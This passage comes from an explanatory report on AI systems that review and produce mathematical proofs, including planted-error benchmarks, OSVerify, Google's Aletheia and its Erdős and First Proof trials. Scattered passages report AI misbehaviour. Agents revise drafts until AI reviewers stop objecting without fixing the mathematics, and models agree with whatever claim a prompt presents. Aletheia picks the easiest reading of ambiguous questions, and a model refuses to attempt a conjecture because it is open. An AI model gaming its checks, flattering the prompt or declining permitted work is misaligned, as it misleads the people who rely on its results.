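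Planting new errors avoids the problem of published corrections. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight subject areas, including circular arguments, faulty inductions and missing cases in proofs. The best system found 71.6% of all the planted errors, according to Litvak (2026) in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* Litvak ran a similar test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, caught 71, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and all the systems together caught 93. Different models found different errors, but running the same model again found no additional ones.

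The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. This is worrying for mathematics too, because a missing condition can make a theorem false. However, the test used psychology papers, so it cannot show how often reviewers would miss a missing condition in a proof.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. In the astrophysics test of *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system detected 70.6% of 177 planted errors. Two open-weights models tuned to review machine-learning papers detected at most 2.3%, and they did hardly better on machine-learning papers.

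These results don't measure what share of a review's comments are correct. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in Litvak's test and caught 71 errors, but nobody checked the other comments. Some of them probably pointed to real problems in the original papers.

### What false alarms do to a review

Suppose a set of papers contains 1,000 propositions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the 980 correct ones, which gives 16 correct flags and 49 false alarms. An expert therefore receives 65 flags, and only about a quarter of them are right. Four wrong propositions remain among the 935 that the reviewer passed.

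In general, if a share *w* of the propositions is wrong, the reviewer catches a share *c* of these and flags a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of flags that are right is

*wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

When errors are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Catching all 20 errors would raise that share only from 25% to 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

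Pooling reviewers, which worked so well in Litvak's test, therefore also adds false alarms. Two reviewers with these rates and independent mistakes would together catch about 19 of the 20 errors, but they would raise about 115 flags. The critical passes in the SNARG prompt are meant to remove false alarms. If a second pass over one reviewer's flags kept 90% of the correct ones and removed 80% of the false alarms, the expert would get about 24 flags, 14 of them right, but would lose one or two real errors that the first pass had caught.

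### Asking for a reason or a counterexample

If the expert gets only a list of 65 doubtful propositions, checking the proofs at two hours each takes 130 hours. If each flag comes with a reason that takes 20 minutes to judge, the total falls to about 22 hours. If each comes with a counterexample that takes five minutes to judge, it falls to between five and six hours. These times are invented, but their ranking is realistic, for the same reasons that Carbone's objection was easier to judge than a whole proof.

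However, a reviewer that reported only counterexamples would miss every faulty proof of a true proposition, because a true proposition has no counterexample. In the SNARG case, the useful reason was a mismatch between two passages and the place where the security argument relied on the stronger one.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a stated reason helps a model judge research-level proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, judged whole proofs and then specific alleged errors in them. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged errors.

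Their system, OSVerify, uses this gap by splitting the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer breaks the proof into progressively smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. The validator, with access to the full proof, then takes one alleged error at a time and classifies it as nonexistent, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is substantial.

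Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the model write out each step of a proof in more detail and list what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from the literature and what is routine. A step passes if the expanded argument is complete. To call a step flawed, the model must produce an "explicit flaw witness", such as an exact false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions fail, and then re-examine it. A step that the model can neither complete nor refute stays open, so the report distinguishes gaps from errors. If the model stops making progress on the open steps, it rejects the proof.

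A witness can be correct and still lead to the wrong verdict. Two valid proofs in Sun's test divided by the diagonal entries of positive semidefinite matrices. The checker objected because those entries can be zero. It was right by the written definition, but specialists in this area assume the entries are positive. An expert would settle the matter quickly and might ask the author to add a sentence.

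### Tests that count both kinds of mistake

Sun measured missed errors and false alarms on proofs written by AI systems for First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research, as did Nie and colleagues. A false alarm here means rejecting a valid proof, so errors are counted by proof, which is cruder than counting them by step. In the figures for Nie and colleagues, voting means that the model judged the whole proof 16 times.

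| Test | Reviewer | Flawed proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun: 10 flawed, 11 valid | GPT-5.4, one prompt for the whole proof | 77% | 24% |
| | Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 90% | 18% |
| | Step-level checker | 100% | 27% |
| Nie and colleagues: 59 flawed, 35 valid | gpt-oss-120b, voting | 36% | At most 5% |
| | OSVerify | 58% | At most 5% |
| | OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62% | At most 5% |

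Sun's checker caught all ten flawed proofs, but so small a sample is weak evidence. A checker that misses a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The checker and the sentence-by-sentence method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but the checker missed one fewer flawed proof and raised one more false alarm. That is better for keeping wrong proofs out of the literature, but worse if experts already have more flagged proofs than they can check.

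Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen discussions of these public problems in training. The wording may also have helped. Woodruff and colleagues observed that their models tend to support whatever claim the prompt presents, and they recommend neutral requests such as "prove or refute".

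Nie and colleagues compared how many flawed proofs each method caught at a fixed false-alarm limit. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve, so the percentages understate what a current model could do. They also chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. The comparison between methods is more reliable, and OSVerify beat voting on all three test sets.

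A single judgement by gpt-oss-120b could not meet the 5% limit on the research-level proofs because it rejected too many valid ones. More votes helped but did not solve the problem. The gains levelled off after a few dozen votes, presumably because the votes reflect the same model's misconceptions.

### Errors that other AI reviews had passed

To check real papers, Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on much stronger models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several cases from autumn 2026. OSVerify found a substantive mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems, which OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after they were corrected.

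In another case, Liu and two co-authors had used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than fifty years. Twelve rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. It ran on an older OpenAI model than one of those reviewers, which suggests that it found the error because of its method rather than a newer model.

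For a third manuscript, its author, Q. Tang, had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex raised no objection, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again.

The confirmed errors are good evidence that a proof can be wrong even when an AI review, or even twelve of them, finds no errors. They are weaker evidence that OSVerify is reliable, because Liu helped to develop the system, the examples are chosen successes, and neither Liu nor Nie and colleagues say how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. Liu also estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours per paper, so some of its advantage may come from the additional computation.

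### What Lean guarantees and what it costs

Lean can certify a proof, which no reviewer described so far can do. Its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, follows fixed rules, so there is no detection rate to estimate. Lean would have stopped the SNARG error. To claim perfect consistency, Guan and Yogev would have had to prove that the shadows match for every *r*, which is not true of their construction. If they had put the weaker property in the definition, the security proof would have failed where it needs a unique shadow.

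The guarantee covers the statement as written in Lean. The kernel cannot check whether this matches the statement in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added force, can reach infinite values in finite time. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. Even when the statements match, the published proof may use a different argument from the formal one and contain its own mistakes.

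Sun sees Lean's dependence on human-built libraries as its main obstacle in advanced subjects. But writing the code is quickly getting easier. In February 2026, Woodruff and colleagues still described automatic translation into Lean as a direction for future research. An employee at zkSecurity has since used language models to formalise a colleague's recent paper. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

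An AI review is far cheaper than formal verification and needs only the paper. A single pass by GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper in Litvak's test. AI review can also check things that can't yet be formalized, such as whether an experiment supports a claim or whether the author has misread a cited theorem.

Most mathematics is still written in prose, including much of what AI produces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of which had not been verified. Within days, according to Liu, it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. For papers like these, an AI review can find errors quickly, and a formal proof can later settle whether the theorem is correct. People also read proofs to understand why a theorem is true, and for that they need a readable argument rather than 17 million lines of code.

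### Strain on peer review

The number of papers was already growing quickly before that release. Jayaram and colleagues count 32,628 submissions to the three largest AI conferences in 2024 and 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate about 74,000 for 2026. They cannot prove that AI caused the growth, but the timing is consistent with that explanation. Woodruff and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in science to move from producing ideas to verifying them, and they think peer review is not prepared for this.

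Fluent writing makes the problem worse, because referees have long used technical competence as a sign that an author knows the subject. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, discusses a paper in *Physics Letters B* that grew out of an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined the paper after publication and concluded that the idea was wrong. He expects more "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct". Woit is more pessimistic and thinks the field had no working way to reject worthless papers even before AI. A commenter on the post objected that "nonsense" was too harsh a word for the paper and welcomed more such papers, hoping they would force journals to raise their standards.

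Google's researchers reply that AI review can absorb some of the load that AI writing creates. How much depends on the share of submissions that are sound. Nie and colleagues give a formula for this. If a share *p* of the papers is valid, and a filter rejects a share *T* of the invalid papers and a share *F* of the valid ones, then for each valid paper that gets through, the experts have to read

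1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

papers in total. Suppose only one in ten is valid, as might happen with a pile of AI-generated proofs. Without a filter the experts read ten papers for each valid one. With OSVerify's rates from the research-level test, *T* = 0.58 and *F* = 0.05, they read five. If nine in ten are valid, the number falls only from 1.11 to 1.05, and the filter wrongly rejects one valid paper in twenty for almost no benefit. Automatic filtering therefore makes sense for a flood of dubious proofs and very little sense for a journal whose submissions are mostly sound.

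Jayaram and colleagues suggest that a preprint server could check every new paper with a single model call, which they say would have caught more than half of the errors in their set of retracted papers. That figure doesn't cover sound papers, which would produce most of the flags. An editor might hold a mistaken objection against a sound paper, so the flags would do the least harm if they went only to the authors, as they did at STOC and ICML.

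Some referees already use AI to write reviews. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, which classed 21% of the reviews for one large 2026 conference as fully AI-generated, against the conference's rules. If authors and referees use the same model, the referee's check adds little, because the authors will already have fixed whatever that model can find. Litvak's pooled results and the Manin constant case both suggest using a different model or method for the second check. zkSecurity has also found in its security audits that reviews work better when another model or agent checks them, though it does not know why.

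## Working on open problems in mathematics and computer science

A reviewer that finds errors in finished papers can also check a proof as it is being written, rejecting bad drafts before a mathematician reads them. Google DeepMind built Aletheia, its mathematics research agent, on this idea. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent. It is one of two papers that Google publicised the day before the Deep Think release, along with the collection by Woodruff and colleagues that includes the SNARG gap. Aletheia works alone once it has a question, whereas most of the researchers in the collection guided Deep Think through long conversations.

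### How Aletheia works

Google first tried giving Deep Think more computation. Scores rose, but mathematicians who assessed the model found that mistakes and invented content still made it unreliable on the long arguments that research requires. The team therefore divided the work among three subagents, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model:

1. The generator drafts a complete solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
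2. The verifier reads the draft and accepts it, asks for minor repairs or judges it critically flawed.
3. The reviser makes any minor repairs and returns the new version to the verifier. A critically flawed draft goes back to the generator, which starts again.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

All three subagents run on Gemini, but the verifier can still catch the generator's mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that a model often recognises a flaw it had overlooked if it examines the finished solution apart from the working that produced it. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to guess or bluff, or because pages of working lend false support to a wrong conclusion.

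If no draft passes, Aletheia reports that it has found no solution. On the doctoral-level exercises of FutureMath Basic, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. A system that answered every problem and got the same number right would give more wrong answers than correct ones. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, because checking takes so much of an expert's time.

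Aletheia also searches the web. Access alone did little to stop it from inventing papers, but it invented far fewer after Google trained the model extensively to use search. It still made subtler errors, such as attributing a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. Running Python code brought only a small further improvement, perhaps because Gemini already calculated well.

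Feng and colleagues measured what the loop adds by giving Deep Think alone 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computation. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia solved, and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

### The test on 700 Erdős problems

Those 13 problems came from a trial that Google ran from 2 to 9 December 2025, in which Aletheia attempted all 700 problems then listed as open on ErdosProblems.com. Thomas Bloom's site tracks 1,179 of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports what happened to every answer.

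| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems Aletheia attempted | 700 |
| Answers it returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed answers | 137 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct only on an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 |
| Solutions already in the literature | 9 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

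Two of the four new solutions settle only part of a problem.

The verifier reduced the mathematicians' reading by about 70%, but more than two-thirds of the answers that it passed and the mathematicians could grade were wrong. Repeatedly revising drafts to pass the verifier may contribute to this, because the verifier can pass answers that a mathematician would reject. The trial didn't measure how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, because the mathematicians graded only the 212 answers that Aletheia returned.

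The 50 answers to unintended readings had several causes. Some problem statements contained transcription errors or omitted a condition, which made them too easy. In one case, Erdős's own published formulation was flawed. More often, Aletheia misread a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. Feng and colleagues also observed that Aletheia tended to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer, a kind of mistake that Lean would not catch.

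Checking whether a correct solution was new took the most effort. The team narrowed the answers to a shortlist of 27, and its specialists then consulted outside experts and searched the literature. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they found earlier work, and again after they published the results. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight known ones.

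For five of the nine problems already solved in print, Aletheia found the published solution. As far as its logs show, it solved the other four independently, and people later found published solutions. One of these solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. Another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The logs can't rule out that Gemini absorbed such arguments in training and reproduced them without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

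Their experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The trial yielded only about one new solution for every 175 problems, and the team graded about 50 answers for each new solution. On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, Feng and colleagues published the full count, which makes the trial more informative than any list of successes.

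### Two of the new solutions

Problem 654 on Bloom's list is whether, among any *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample has *n* = 4*m* points, half on the vertical axis at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ and half on the horizontal axis at 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ, where *k* ranges over *m* positive whole numbers.

The points 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ on the horizontal axis are equally far from any given point on the vertical axis, so the 2*m* points on the horizontal axis give only *m* distances. The other points on the vertical axis give at most 2*m* − 1, so the total is at most 3*m* − 1, less than three-quarters of *n*. The same count applies to points on the horizontal axis.

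No circle passes through four of the points either. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so a circle through four points would contain two on each axis. A standard theorem on intersecting lines and circles implies that the distances from the centre of the cross to the two vertical points would have the same product as the distances to the two horizontal points. A power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible for positive exponents.

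The argument is elementary and takes a few minutes to check. Erdős had also posed a version in which no three points lie on a line. This construction puts all the points on two lines, and Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong, so Google counts the solution as partial.

Problem 1051 is more substantial. It concerns increasing whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … that grow very fast, so that the 2ⁿ-th root of *a*ₙ eventually stays above some number larger than 1. The problem asks whether

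1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must.

Suppose the sum were a fraction with denominator *q*. Let *P*ₙ be the product of the first *n* numbers and *R*ₙ the part of the sum from 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) onwards. Multiplying *R*ₙ by *qP*ₙ clears every denominator, so the result is a positive whole number for every *n*. Aletheia showed that this forces the sequence to grow regularly, with *a*ₙ close to *L* to the power 2ⁿ for some *L* greater than 1. Then *P*ₙ is roughly *L* to the power 2·2ⁿ, and *R*ₙ is roughly *L* to the power −3·2ⁿ. So *qP*ₙ*R*ₙ shrinks towards zero, which is impossible if it is always a positive whole number, and the sum must be irrational.

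Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer. Four accepted it, but one rejected it because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without details. They could not settle the disagreement, so the paper uses a proof from another run. Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's authors, later formalised the solution in Lean. He and four other mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Deep Think on a broader theorem, which became a research paper.

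### Eigenweights and Google's scale

Aletheia's most independent result by early 2026 concerns eigenweights, constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, which applies geometry to questions about numbers. Tony Feng and two colleagues had calculated some examples but didn't know a general formula. One family of eigenweights, whose values they already knew, became a problem in an internal Google test. Earlier models failed several times before the system that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad solved it, and the three mathematicians preferred its proof to their own.

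Google then gave Aletheia the general problem, in three prompts for three families of groups. It solved each with methods from algebraic combinatorics that Feng and his colleagues did not know. The mathematics came entirely from Aletheia, but a person wrote the final paper because the mathematicians involved believe that authors must be able to answer for everything in a paper, including how it credits earlier work.

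Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo also collaborated with Aletheia while studying independent sets, which are collections of points in a network with no two directly connected. Aletheia proposed the overall strategy for a difficult theorem, and they worked out the proof, in places keeping only Aletheia's statements and finding their own arguments. For a paper on decision-making algorithms, the number theorist Carlo Pagano had proved a sufficient bound, and Aletheia then found a better one.

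Feng and colleagues grade results by significance and autonomy to show such differences. For autonomy, H means people did the main work, C means people and AI both contributed something essential, and A means AI produced essentially all the mathematics. They graded their own results as follows.

| Level | Standard | Results and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Olympiad problem or doctoral exercise | Erdős 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
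| 1 | New, but too minor for a research paper | Erdős 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal | Eigenweights (A); independent sets and the generalised Erdős 1051 (C); two other papers (H) |
| 3 | Major advance, at the level of the top five general journals | None |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | None |

The scale guards against the most common exaggeration, which is making the solution of an obscure old problem sound like a breakthrough. It is less useful for comparing papers within level 2, which covers the vast majority of professional papers, from very minor to extremely influential ones. An A also doesn't indicate who chose the question. In the eigenweights case, choosing it required specialists who knew what was missing and why it mattered.

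The table also does not give a success rate. Several of the papers came from chance successes in a wider testing effort, in which Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the research problems.

### First Proof and the meaning of "autonomous"

First Proof offered a fairer comparison between AI systems. On 5 February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, so AI systems could not look them up, apart from a sketch for one problem. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller statements that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. The organisers released their solutions at the end of 13 February. Tests of AI review also used proofs for these problems.

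*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs. Run A used the model behind the February version of Deep Think, and run B used a January model. Both returned answers to the same six problems and nothing for the other four.

| Problem | Run A | Run B | Experts who accepted the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | 4 of 4 |
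| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct by majority | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |

Google's headline result of six out of ten counts the better of two runs' answers to each problem. Run A solved four, and run B solved five. Still, most of the answers each run gave were right. That was a clear improvement on the Erdős trial, though both the models and the type of problem had changed.

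The experts who disagreed about problem 8 differed over whether a step that smooths a surface along its edges had enough detail. They found no error in the argument. Google counted an answer as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions, and experts apply that standard differently. Some of the evaluators had ties to Google.

Problem 7 was the most impressive success. A 2023 book had listed it as open, and Feng and colleagues would have considered Aletheia's solution worth publishing if the organisers had not solved it first. Problem 7 took more than ten times as much computation as any of their earlier problems. Run A failed on it because it used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without proving that the rule's finiteness conditions held.

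The organisers wanted AI to work without human input "for any mathematical idea or content". Google interpreted this strictly while Aletheia was producing its answers. The team copied the questions word for word, put every answer through the same automatic review prompt and did not ask for clarifications. But mathematicians chose the preferred answer after both runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this drew on their expertise, but note that the rules did not seem to forbid choosing among many attempts.

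How much a person contributes by selecting an answer depends on the number of attempts. Choosing between two answers adds little, as the separate scores of the two runs show, but finding the one correct proof among a hundred is much of the mathematical work.

OpenAI took a looser approach with an internal model and said six of its solutions were highly likely to be correct. One soon turned out to be flawed, but experts regard the other five as correct, according to Feng and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model but did not disclose how. Its five solutions and Google's six therefore measure different things, so the totals alone are not enough to rank the systems.

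It is hard to say whether even a request for clarification counts as a mathematical contribution. Referees often ask authors to explain a step, and such a question may contain no mathematical idea. But the person asking has to know the subject to see which step needs explaining. Publishing the full exchange, as Google did for Aletheia, lets readers judge how much a person contributed.

The public version of Deep Think also solved problem 10, with essential help from two experts, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, who sampled several outputs and combined the best parts. This is closer to what a subscriber could do in February than either Aletheia run was.

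### Researchers as advisers

Google worked with experts on 18 research problems in computer science, economics and physics for the collection by Woodruff and colleagues. Most of the researchers used an internal version of Deep Think with additional training and a long series of automatic checks after each answer. Typically, a researcher began with a broad question to see whether the model understood the problem. The researcher then divided the problem into lemmas, pointed out specific mistakes, and asked for another attempt. Google compares the researcher's role to an adviser's, and some researchers call the process "vibe-proving".

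One method, which Luong and Mirrokni call balanced prompting, is to ask for a proof or a refutation in the same prompt. This counters the model's tendency to support whatever claim the prompt presents, because a counterexample is an equally acceptable answer. If one attempt returns a proof and another returns a counterexample, the researcher knows that at least one is wrong.

Other methods control what goes into the prompt. Researchers can ask the model to list every outside theorem that a proof needs, then look up the exact statements and add them to the next prompt. Sometimes less context works better. When the model recognised a conjecture from an uploaded paper, it occasionally refused to attempt it because it was open. Usually, the model would try once the paper was removed and the prompt gave only the definitions and the statement.

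Deep Think helped with a conjecture about Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points when extra junctions are allowed. The conjecture is that, among certain arrangements of points, a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, has the shortest network. Deep Think found a map from any of the other arrangements to the simplex that never increases the distance between two points.

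The map covers only the given points, but the network also has junctions. Kirszbraun's theorem extends such a map to the whole space, again without increasing any distance. Applying the extended map to the entire network gives a new network that connects the corners of the simplex and is no longer than the original. The theorem comes from a different branch of mathematics, and a specialist in networks might never have encountered it. In such cases, a model's broad knowledge can make up for knowing any one field less deeply.

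In a few cases the researchers automated the feedback. For a calculation about cosmic strings, the system wrote code to test its own formulas and used the errors to correct them. Most of the successes still depended on an expert who could tell promising ideas from bad ones. The collection describes cases that worked, and the researchers did not report how many problems they tried and abandoned, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 18 problems. About half of the results were aimed at strong conferences, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had already accepted one.

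### A counterexample with three items

The smallest of these results needs no advanced mathematics. It concerns items that arrive one at a time in random order. Each must go immediately and permanently to one of several agents, and the goal is to maximize the total value of the agents' bundles. The agents' valuations are submodular, meaning that an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one contained in it.

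The greedy algorithm gives each item to the agent whose total value would rise most. Researchers judge it by its competitive ratio, the share of the best possible total that it is guaranteed to achieve. If an adversary chooses the order in which items arrive, the ratio is 0.5. In 2015, Nitish Korula and colleagues proved that it is at least 0.5052 when the order is random. They also proposed a conjecture that would have raised the bound to 0.567.

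The conjecture compares two changes to the order in which items arrive. One moves an item to the end, and the other leaves it in place and adds a copy at the end. In each case, the greedy algorithm gains some value from the final item. The conjecture is that this gain, summed over all items and averaged over all orders, is no larger for copying than for moving. This seems plausible because the copy arrives when the agents already have the original and every other item.

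Woodruff and colleagues report that researchers gave the model the 2015 paper and asked it to find and solve an open question in it. In a single answer, the model chose this conjecture and refuted it with a counterexample involving two agents and three items, A, B and C. The agents value the bundles as follows.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10 |
| B | 10.1 | 7 |
| C | 10.1 | 11 |
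| A and B | 15.2 | 17 |
| A and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| B and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 25.3 | 21 |

In the order A, B, C, agent 1 gets A, because it is worth 10.1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. B would add 5.1 to the value of agent 1's bundle and 7 to agent 2's, so agent 2 gets it. The last item, C, goes to agent 1, where it adds 10.1, compared with 9 for agent 2.

Suppose a copy of one item arrives. An agent who already has the item gains nothing, so the copy goes to the other agent. A copy of A adds 10 to agent 2's bundle, a copy of B adds 5.1 to agent 1's, and a copy of C adds 9 to agent 2's. The three gains total 24.1. The same calculation for every order gives the following results.

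| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Gain from the last item | Total gain from the three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | B | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| A, C, B | A, B | C | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| B, A, C | B, C | A | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| B, C, A | A, B | C | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| C, A, B | A, B | C | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| C, B, A | A, B | C | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| Sum | | | 40.6 | 122.6 |

Moving a given item to the end of a random order leaves the others in random order. Adding up the gains for all three items therefore gives three times the average gain from the last item, which is 3 × 40.6/6 = 20.3. Copying gains slightly more on average, 122.6/6 or about 20.43, so the conjecture is false.

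The order A, B, C causes the failure. Agent 2 has only B, and its values for A and B add up, so a copy of A is still worth the full 10 to it. The intuition behind the conjecture does not account for a copy going to an agent who does not have the original.

The researchers checked the arithmetic, and readers can check it from the two tables. The counterexample rules out one way of proving the 0.567 bound, but the greedy algorithm might still achieve that ratio, and its exact ratio remains unknown. Luong and Mirrokni write that experts had tried for a decade to prove the conjecture. They also write that under the conjecture a copy is "always" less valuable, although the conjecture concerns an average. The counterexample's small size suggests that people had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into looking for a counterexample.

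### From Aletheia to Gemini 4

Google's next system gave mathematicians more control. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) introduced a workbench in May where mathematicians direct AI agents that search the literature, run computations and try to prove theorems. The workbench scored 48% on the top tier of FrontierMath, where the 2025 version of Deep Think had scored 10%. Early users solved open problems with it and found references they had missed.

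Adding more agents does not remove the weakness that the Erdős trial exposed. Agents that revise their work until AI reviewers approve it can satisfy the reviewers without fixing the mathematics. For example, a revision might replace a doubtful step with a vaguer one that the reviewers no longer object to. A mathematician who follows the work as it develops is more likely to notice this than one who sees only the approved version.

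By late 2026, AI systems were working on much harder problems. Liu recounts that OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August, all with Lean certificates. In November, Google posted six papers by Cogentic, a multi-agent system that runs on Gemini 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people contributed only the initial prompts.

Two of the papers concern splitting a whole number *N* into its prime factors. The fastest practical method, the number field sieve, takes roughly

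exp(*c* (log *N*)^(1/3) (log log *N*)^(2/3))

steps with *c* about 1.92, but this estimate relies on unproven assumptions. Cogentic proved a bound of the same form for a randomised algorithm without those assumptions, improving on a record from 1992. Its constant *c* is 105, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. For a 2048-bit number, the formula then gives far more steps than trying every possible divisor one by one. The result is therefore important for theory but has no practical use in breaking encryption.

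In early December, a year after Aletheia began working on the Erdős problems, Google DeepMind and Pagano posted a proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes two papers totaling 261 pages.

The conjecture concerns number systems in which factorisation is not unique. For example, if the square root of −5 is added to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. A finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. The number of such elements is always a power of 5, such as 1, 5 or 25.

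In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers, have an average of exactly 2 5-torsion elements. The average would be 2, for example, if a quarter of the fields had five such elements and the rest had one. Cohen and Lenstra made the same prediction for every odd prime in place of 5. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved the case of 3 in 1971, but nobody had proved the case of 5.

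The new proof shows that the average for 5 approaches 2. The best earlier result, by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, did not show that the average stays finite. His bound on the total number of 5-torsion elements for all fields up to size *X* was slightly above *X* to the power 5/4. The number of those fields is proportional to *X*, so his bound on the average was about *X* to the power 1/4, which grows with *X*.

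The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that Cogentic and a successor called Aletheia2 did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with Pagano as the only human collaborator. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems in both papers, without adding any axioms of its own. The shorter paper shows, among other things, that a positive proportion of both real and imaginary quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

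The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude in November settled a far more famous problem, but the Cohen–Lenstra result is the clearest measure of Google's own progress. In February, Google had placed nothing above level 2 on its scale. The Cohen–Lenstra result, which specialists had considered almost out of reach, is a strong candidate for level 3, although that judgement is left to mathematicians. Its autonomy is harder to grade, because someone would have to establish what Pagano contributed and whether the agents could have finished without it.

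## Interpreting data and modelling physical systems

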